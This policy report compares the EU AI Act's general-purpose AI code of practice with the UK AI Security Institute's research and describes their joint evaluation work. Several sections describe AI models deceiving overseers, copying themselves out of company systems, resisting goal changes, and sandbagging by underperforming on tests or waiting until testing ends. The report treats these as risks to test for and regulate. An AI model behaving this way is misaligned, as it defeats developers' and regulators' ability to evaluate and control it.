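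The smaller model could still cross the threshold, because the formula covers only the main training run. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total also includes other work done to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating artificial training data. Another 2 × 10^24 operations of this kind would bring the smaller model to 1.1 × 10^25.

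Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A company may train a large model badly, or get dangerous capabilities out of a small one. The Act allows for both cases. A company whose model passes the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, lists the criteria on its website about the Act, and they include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

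The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected the threshold to become outdated. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, the makers of models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. If the threshold stayed the same, companies well behind the frontier would have to follow rules meant for the leaders. The drafters urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, to consider capability as well as compute, and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

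### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties, on top of those for all general-purpose models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
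- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

These duties are short and general, so a developer would not know from them how long to test a model, what level of risk is too high, or whether "without undue delay" means two days or two months. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such details and requires the drafters to take international approaches into account. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, including Yoshua Bengio of the *International AI Safety Report*. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

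The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law, and companies that do not sign must show by other adequate means that they meet the same duties.

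A developer that ignores the EU code must still comply with Article 55, so the code is voluntary in a different sense from the commitments Britain relies on.

### From framework to list of risks

A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks. In the framework, the signatory must state who in the company is responsible and when during development it will run extra, lighter tests, for instance each time training passes a certain amount of compute. It must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

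The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model falls under the rules. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests its precautions are inadequate.

Next, the company identifies the risks of the particular model. Samwald and colleagues specify four that no signatory may leave out:

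- **CBRN**: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably control a model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself, resists changes to its goals or improves AI without human involvement.
- **Cyber offence**: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
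- **Harmful manipulation**: the model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also list other risks the model could pose under five headings taken from the legal definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider examples including discrimination, child sexual abuse material, concentration of power, and risks to privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health and the environment. It then assesses each risk and decides which are systemic for this model. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The company also considers whether the harm could happen quickly, be hard to reverse or be caused by only a few people.

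A company can therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, provided it describes its reasoning to the AI Office. It cannot exclude loss of control this way, because that is one of the four compulsory risks. Rights also matter to those four risks. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, and their description of manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as ethnicity.

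### Testing the model and deciding whether to proceed

For each systemic risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. It collects information that does not depend on the model, for example from past incidents or interviews with experts, and then tests the model. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express this estimate as a probability or just as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". This flexibility is sensible where good data do not exist, but it will make companies' estimates hard to compare.

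Samwald and colleagues are much more demanding about the tests. A model can look safer than it is if testers don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities, so they must put at least as much skill into this as a relevant criminal or terrorist could. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Where necessary, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them. The drafters consider 20 business days long enough for most tests.

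The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of danger, called tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose a company sets three tiers for biological risk. A model in the first can explain published biology, one in the second can help a trained biologist with a dangerous experiment, and one in the third can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen.

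Even if the company's new model narrowly fails the tests for the third tier, the company must leave a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The tests may have missed something, users may get round the safeguards, and the model may become more capable after release. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed with further development, its own use of the model or public release. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

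The main weakness of this step is that companies write their own criteria. Two developers could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions, each following its own framework correctly. Developers must justify their risk tiers to the AI Office, and the Commission can use its legal powers if it thinks the tiers are too lenient. But nobody has set a common level of acceptable risk, so the code regulates the process of deciding more than the outcome.

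Safety measures, one of two kinds of safeguard, make the model itself less dangerous. A company can remove hazardous material from its training data, train it to refuse certain requests, monitor what people ask it, or give access to vetted users first. Whichever measures it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

To prevent theft or leaks, companies must at a minimum plan for an attack by a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They must also protect against insiders. Samwald and colleagues include AI models among these, since a model could try to copy itself out of the company's systems. These security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

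### What do companies have to report?

Before releasing a model, the company writes a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't see only favorable examples. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

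The AI Office does not have to approve the report and may not receive it until the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send the full version 15 business days later if it immediately sends an interim one with its main reasons. Companies then update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The reports give officials much more information than they would otherwise have, but not necessarily in time to stop a release.

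**Independent evaluators** are meant to check the company's own tests. They must be financially and managerially independent of the company and free to reach their own conclusions. A company can do without them if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may become important, as few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks.

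After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model. It must not retaliate against researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

**Serious incidents** have their own reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

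| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

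The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Breaches of fundamental rights are on the list, so a company could still have to report a case of discrimination even if it had decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. But discrimination is much harder to notice than a power cut.

Most of this system depends on companies reporting honestly to the AI Office, so whistleblowers are an important check. Samwald and colleagues name protecting them from retaliation as one sign that a company has a healthy attitude to risk. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that the law still protected whistleblowers too weakly and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

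CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". It expects real improvements in safety if enough companies adopt the code.

### How discrimination left the list

Four compulsory risks remained after three rounds of drafting. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) proposed six risks in November 2024 and asked the public which others to add. Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five.

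| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Compulsory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Possible cause of loss of control |
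| Manipulation | Compulsory, with disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | An example that companies must consider |

In December the drafters had explained how they chose the risks. They preferred risks that major international frameworks recognised, that developers could assess themselves, and that researchers or companies had some experience assessing. Discrimination met these criteria well enough to stay on the list. The drafters were thinking of models used widely in important automated decisions, or built into many other products that would inherit the same bias. They excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression.

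Civil society groups thought even this was too narrow. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal" (CDT, 2024). It argued that developers might neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom equality law exists to protect. It also pointed out that nobody yet knew exactly how that law applied to general-purpose models, so a company could not easily tell which discrimination was illegal.

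In the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list. A company had to assess a risk on this list further only if it was specific to the high-impact capabilities of the company's model. The drafters agreed that these risks were serious but wrote that they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which covers the largest technology companies).

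CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both grounds. On the law, it cites Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of such models. It also argues that these models are dangerous because of their reach as well as their capabilities. When thousands of products depend on one model, a familiar bias can do far more damage than it would in a single employer's software.

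CDT adds that discrimination can grow with capability. It cites research on African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against people who used it. This is a difficulty for the drafters, but it does not show that the prejudice is specific to the most advanced models, because a risk that gets worse with scale can still exist in small ones.

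Its case against relying on other laws is stronger:

- The AI Act's main protections for rights apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them. If hiring software discriminates because of the model it uses, its supplier may be unable to fix the fault, since redesigning the software does not change the model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many model developers do not run one.
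- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- Data protection law does apply to some models, but authorities decide case by case, and it was still unclear what developers had to do.

The drafters probably had the better argument about the definition's wording. The articles of a law bind companies, while recitals only help to interpret them, and under Article 3(65) a systemic risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs called this requirement the core component of the definition. A short list also helps regulators concentrate on dangers that no other authority is looking for.

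But this reasoning works only if the other laws fill the gap. That became harder to argue in 2026, when legislators used the AI Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

The final code moved a little way towards its critics. CDT had complained that the third draft left out environmental risks and encouraged companies to ignore fundamental rights. Companies must now consider both and document how they did so. The final text did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. It also requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CDT had criticised the same approach in the third draft for making secrecy the default.

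The third draft came out less than four weeks after Kyle announced that AISI would not focus on bias. The drafters gave reasons drawn from EU law, and the timing does not show that Britain influenced them. But both sides had removed discrimination from the main risks to test for in the most advanced models, and both said that other parts of the state would deal with it.

### Who has signed?

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code. They include most of the leading Western developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter probably doesn't apply to some of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many frontier developers the chapter covers. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently.

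Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with systemic risk. It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page on the drafting process, recorded in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign the code at all. The company complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. If these companies offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, they must still meet the duties in Article 55 and convince the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

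### What can the Commission do to a company that does not comply?

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers under the AI Act:

- **Demand information.** It can require a provider to hand over documents about a model (Article 91).
- **Inspect the model.** If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The provider has to give access, which can include the source code (Article 92).
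- **Restrict it.** It can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or limit, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
- **Fine the provider.** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, or 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent would be only €3 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the original duties, refusing it access to a model or ignoring its demands.

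Signing the code does not protect a company from any of this. The Commission enforces the Act, so missing one of the code's deadlines would be evidence that the company had not reported an incident "without undue delay", but not an offence in itself. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

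AISI has none of these powers, but it had enough specialists to do the testing, and the drafters of the EU code wanted the same for the AI Office. In July 2025 the code's chairs and vice-chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for the Commission to recruit more like AISI, with higher pay, faster hiring and trips to California to approach candidates in person. They warned that many of the best people would otherwise go to AISI in Britain, which "does not even have regulation to enforce".

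## How closely do the EU's systemic risks match those the British institute studies?

AISI studies all four risks that the EU code makes compulsory. Both sides mean nearly the same thing by cyberattacks and loss of control, and test for them in similar ways. They probably agree about chemical and biological weapons too, although AISI's public research agenda leaves out the details of that work. They differ more on manipulation.

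The table compares the code, written by Samwald and colleagues, with the research agenda of the AI Security Institute.

| Compulsory risk in the code | What the code covers | What AISI studies | Same threat? | Similar tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Attacks and accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials | Mainly chemical and biological misuse | Largely | Unknown, because AISI withholds details |
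| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Attacks on critical infrastructure and profitable cybercrime | Yes, though AISI's scope is wider | Yes |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Systems that cause harm without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | Manipulation, emotional attachment and unnoticed influence, mostly in individuals | Partly | Partly |

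### Cyberattacks and loss of control

A model can make cyberattacks worse by helping beginners or by letting experts do more damage. Samwald and colleagues include both, but only for large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Thousands of small extortion attempts would interest AISI, but a company might argue they were too crude to count under the code.

By 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills, such as finding flaws in software and developing malicious programs. Automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get from a model, so specialists also probe models by hand and record how much human help an AI agent needs. AISI has since tested seven language models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long sequence of attack steps.

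AISI also planned to give some inexperienced people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they completed the same cyber tasks. Researchers call the difference "uplift". If 30 of 100 beginners broke into a test network with the model and 10 of 100 without it, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. Samwald and colleagues list human uplift studies among the methods companies can use. These studies measure almost exactly what Samwald and colleagues mean by lowering the barriers to entry for attackers, so a company could probably use AISI's methods to follow the EU code.

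The match is just as close on loss of control. AISI asks whether models could escape human control and whether they would try. Samwald and colleagues make the same distinction, listing abilities, such as evading oversight or automating AI research, separately from tendencies, such as seeking power or colluding with other models. AISI's RepliBench, the set of 50 self-replication tasks, measures an ability.

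Tendencies are harder to measure because a model may rarely act on them. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action once in every 10,000 runs. The chance that testers never see it in 1,000 runs is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

Nine times out of ten, the testers would wrongly conclude that the model never does it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a form of sandbagging, which the EU code tells companies to guard against. A model could also sandbag by waiting until a date after the tests have ended. AISI is researching how to detect sandbagging, for instance by monitoring a model's written reasoning. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

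### Weapons and manipulation

Both sides worry that a model could help people make a weapon they could not have made without it. The code also covers accidents and radiological and nuclear dangers, whereas British ministers and AISI usually mention only chemical and biological weapons.

Because AISI keeps the details of its tests secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it and the EU would judge the same model equally dangerous. Samwald and colleagues allow for secrecy by accepting "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which let testers assess a model without using the secret information.

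Samwald and colleagues are concerned with manipulation on a scale that could undermine elections or distort important decisions. AISI also fears manipulation of large groups, but most of its experiments examine effects on individual users. A chatbot that makes a lonely person dependent on it falls well within AISI's work. Under the code, a company might not consider this harmful manipulation, though it would have to consider public mental health when compiling its list of risks.

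The tests reflect this difference. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in text and speech across five languages. The results would be relevant to the code, because Samwald and colleagues mention people who are unaware that a model is influencing them. But a model could pass this test and still be very good at spreading political propaganda.

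In its experiments on deception, AISI also looks for groups that are easier to deceive than others. This work comes close to the code's concern with exploitation based on protected characteristics, though AISI no longer studies discrimination as such.

### No common limit

Companies set their own limits under the code, and AISI's accounts of its research into the four risks do not set any.

The EU has a legal process for enforcing limits but no common limit, while Britain has neither, so the lack of a common limit on both sides should not be counted as agreement.

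The EU and AISI expect similar arguments from developers. AISI researches "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A good safety case could probably also be the core of the model report the EU code requires.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including Britain, and a representative of the EU agreed to help identify thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* calls this the first such agreement. Ministers hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

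### What only one side includes

| Subject | EU code | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and embezzlement | Not among the named examples | Studied by the criminal misuse team |
| Child sexual abuse material | An example that companies must consider | An "emerging area" |
| Threats to the economy | An example that companies must consider | Studied under societal resilience |
| Discrimination and privacy | Examples that companies must consider | Not on the agenda |
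| Concentration of power, the environment and animal welfare | Examples that companies must consider | Not on the agenda |

The focus on child sexual abuse is less distinctively British than Kyle's announcements suggested. Five months after the UK government announced AISI's criminal misuse team, Samwald and colleagues included child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent among the examples companies must consider.

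Fraud is a clearer difference. The AI Security Institute looks for the stages of a crime where AI would help an offender most, and for ways AI could let offenders reach more victims. It then tests how much models can help. A fraudster might need to find likely victims, impersonate someone the victims trust and move the money. If a model made only the impersonation easier, the police and developers should concentrate on that stage.

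The EU and AISI also choose their risks by different rules. The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced models, so a company could argue that fraud does not qualify because weak models can already write scam emails. Fraud fits much better under AISI's looser test, which considers factors such as whether a risk is severe and widespread, whether advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government body is well placed to help.

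Discrimination could also have fitted AISI's published criteria. The Center for Democracy & Technology's evidence that prejudice can grow as models become more capable would be a good reason for AISI to study it. Kyle's decision, rather than the criteria, therefore explains why AISI dropped the subject.

AISI's work on societal resilience covers a fair amount of the "society as a whole" category in the EU's definition of systemic risk, including unstable markets and AI failures in critical infrastructure. Protecting individual rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, remains mostly an EU concern.

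### How the lists came to overlap

The most direct source is older than both the code and AISI. On 30 October 2023 the G7 released a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Crouse (2023) notes in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* that Britain and the EU both took part in the G7's work. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists seven kinds of risk, beginning with CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities and ending with chain reactions that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

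EU legislators used these seven kinds of risk, in the same order and often in the same words, in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in its online guide. They also copied the phrase "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", which seems to be missing a comma after "design". They left out a reminder that offensive cyber skills can also be useful for defence. Before the list, they added the phrase about misuse and "unintended issues of control" that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

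Most of the recital's list of frontier risks therefore came from the G7 code rather than the Bletchley summit, which opened two days after the code was published. The EU had helped produce the code, so it was not simply adopting a British idea.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) added detail about two of the dangers. Ministers described as severe the risks that a model might meaningfully help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not list cyberattacks as a severe risk, and they mentioned manipulation only as a way for a model to escape oversight, so the statement cannot explain the EU's whole list.

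Seoul's larger contribution was to the code's method. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that much of the EU code's structure was already in those commitments.

| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 |
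|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable | Define measurable tiers of risk |
| Do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Do not proceed while the risks are unacceptable |
| Explain whether and how governments and others take part in assessing risks | Explain whether and how governments and others influence the decision to proceed |

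The Seoul commitments do not name particular dangers such as pathogens or cyberattacks. They also give a special role to each company's "home government", meaning that of the country where it is headquartered. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the United States. The EU code gives the Union a role that the Seoul commitments do not, because companies report to the AI Office wherever they are based.

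Companies influenced the EU's choice of risks. They had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, so the frameworks were due while experts were still drafting the EU's code. The drafters preferred risks that somebody already had experience assessing, which favoured the dangers that frontier developers were testing for.

The code soon affected what companies wrote. A developer's *Safety and Security Framework*, dated August 2025, a month after the final code, uses the code's four compulsory risks as its primary categories. The same companies give AISI access to their models, so British officials will probably see the EU's categories in developers' documents even though no British law requires them.

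### A shared report and shared experts

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and Bengio led it. In Seoul, the EU's representative and ministers noted the interim version and promised to work together on later ones. The 2025 edition warns about models' own behaviour, a warning that techUK highlights and Kyle repeated. The EU code's list of sources of systemic risk contains a counterpart to this warning.

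Bengio also chaired one of the code's working groups. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the same group, had been a lead writer of the report. Another vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to set up AISI while he was an adviser in the British technology department. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the working group on governance, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that has long studied the regulation of frontier models.

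Because of these connections, British and EU officials were probably hearing similar advice. Holzinger and Knill would class this as communication. But the experts did not act for Britain. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that the Commission selected them after an open call. They worked alongside people with other backgrounds, such as Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The shared experts explain the code's detailed testing requirements better than they explain its list of risks. Three of the four risks that the code requires providers to assess were in Recital 110 before the Commission appointed anyone to draft the code.

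### Which side moved?

Recital 110 of the AI Act already listed CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control when the EU published the Act in July 2024. It covered harmful manipulation only in part, as disinformation. The recital is a serious objection to the explanation that both sides moved closer, the EU by adding frontier risks to a law about rights and Britain by narrowing its own list. The EU had made its big change, adding rules for general-purpose models, before Labour took office.

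Despite this objection, the code did change something. In the recital, legislators listed discrimination and privacy alongside weapons and cyberattacks, without ranking them. The code's drafters gave the frontier risks priority by making only four risks compulsory, and they set out what companies should do about them.

Britain also changed its priorities more than it changed its list of catastrophic dangers. AISI's clearest changes after July 2024 were dropping bias and adding fraud and other crime.

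Britain and the EU named roughly the same four dangers in both 2024 and 2025. Both also named discrimination in 2024, but a year later neither treated it as a main risk to test for in frontier models. This looks more like parallel movement than convergence. On crime they moved slightly apart, because Britain created a team to study fraud and the EU code has no equivalent.

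## How do the AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office work together?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU's AI Office cooperate mainly through an international network of ten public bodies, in which they have run the same cyber tests on the same models. They have not published a memorandum with each other or announced any exchange of staff, although both have made direct agreements with other partners. In November 2026 British and EU leaders announced a Digital Partnership that might bring the two closer, but had not yet decided what it would contain.

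### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024). Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. The AI Office represents the Commission, while France has its own seat.

In December 2025 the members took "safety" out of the network's name, as AISI had done with its own ten months earlier. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects the focus on measurement, and the members can probably agree on how to measure what a model can do whatever their laws,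 but each government still decides what to do about the results.

The AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office have agreed on some general principles. The Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and estimate how uncertain their results are. Members had not agreed on how much evaluators should publish about tests that someone could learn from to do harm.

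The network completed its first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The EU code of practice normally requires developers of the riskiest models to use such evaluators, so British-coordinated guidance could well influence how companies follow EU rules. Singapore, Canada and France wrote papers on questions the network had left open, but the institute mentions none by the AI Office.

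### Three joint tests

Network members have also tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises the network had published by October 2026.

| Exercise | What members tested | AISI's role | AI Office's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on three benchmarks, partly to compare languages | Joint leader, with the United States and Singapore | Not documented |
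| February 2025 | Two models' safeguards in ten languages; cyber skills | Led the cyber work | Contributed to discussions and the cyber analysis |
| July 2025 | AI agents' behaviour when faced with fraud, sensitive information and cyber tasks | Led the cyber work | Ran cyber tests and analysed the results |

The February 2025 exercise showed how unreliable automated scoring can be. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model judged the answers, and human reviewers then checked them. The two disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. In the July exercise, which used two AI judges, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 percent depending on the judge. An institute that relied on automated scores could therefore pass a model that human reviewers would fail.

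The cyber part of the July exercise is the best evidence of direct technical cooperation between AISI and the AI Office. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two bodies and Australia tested two open-source models on 119 tasks. Many were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to obtain hidden text.

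All three institutes began by giving a model ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time, such as the instructions or the tools available to the model. They wanted to know which settings would change the result, since two governments could otherwise disagree about a model only because they had tested it differently.

The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the "temperature", which makes answers more random, made one model do worse but left the other largely unaffected. Allowing more tokens helped little. One model ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder benchmark, but it barely improved when the testers doubled its limit.

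The number of attempts mattered more. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester who tried once would probably conclude that the model could not do the task, but an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed. AISI and the AI Office therefore need to agree on the number of attempts before they can compare results.

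The AI Office had made quick progress. In March 2025 it had not yet carried out any technical evaluations, according to *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief on the two bodies (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Four months later it was running tests in the joint exercise.

Adan and colleagues found that Britain had a leading role in all three testing exercises, while the AI Office ran models in one and designed none. They call this "execution without design". They relied on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so the Office may have done more than the reports show.

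AISI also supplied much of the software. It had already released Inspect, its framework for testing models, as open source, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In the July exercise, AISI suggested code for converting different models' messages and tool use into Inspect's standard format. The institutes also used HiBayES, an AISI program that estimates how much each setting affects a model's success. Because Inspect is open source, the AI Office can use it without an agreement with Britain, but using it in a joint exercise does not show that the Office relies on it to enforce the AI Act.

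The cyber tests used open-source models, so neither side had to hand over a company's secrets or the results of a confidential test.

### No agreement of their own

By late November 2026, neither side had published a memorandum between AISI and the AI Office. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes cooperation on digital policy as mainly dialogue, information exchange and work in international forums. On AI, it mentions joint work on standards and the network's shared approaches to evaluation, but no agreement between the two bodies.

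The AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office have both signed agreements with others. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes an April 2024 memorandum with Britain to share information and exchange expert staff. Britain signed another in May 2026 with Australia, whose own institute was still being set up, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). EU Reporter reported that the AI Office had concluded an arrangement with Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

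Britain has also made agreements on AI with individual EU members. *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*, an article in Government Technology, reports a joint statement in which the two governments call the safe development of advanced AI a "common strategic interest". Germany was planning its own AI safety body. Such ties may give AISI useful partners inside the EU, but the AI Office, not the German government, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

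The Commission can make direct agreements with British bodies. In May 2024 its digital department, which includes the AI Office, signed an arrangement with the communications regulator Ofcom. They planned joint training, meetings of experts and studies on subjects such as protecting children online. AISI is a less obvious counterpart for the AI Office because it enforces no law, whereas Ofcom and the Commission both enforce laws on online platforms.

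### What might the Digital Partnership add?

At their summit on 20 November 2026, British and EU leaders agreed to launch a Digital Partnership early the following year. According to paragraph 54 of their joint statement, quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, the partnership "could cover" areas such as "artificial intelligence, including AI security and safety", quantum technology, digital identity wallets and online safety.

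The new statement made AI safety a subject of a standing partnership. This went further than the security partnership of May 2025, in which the UK and the EU agreed to exchange views on the responsible use of AI in security, according to techUK.

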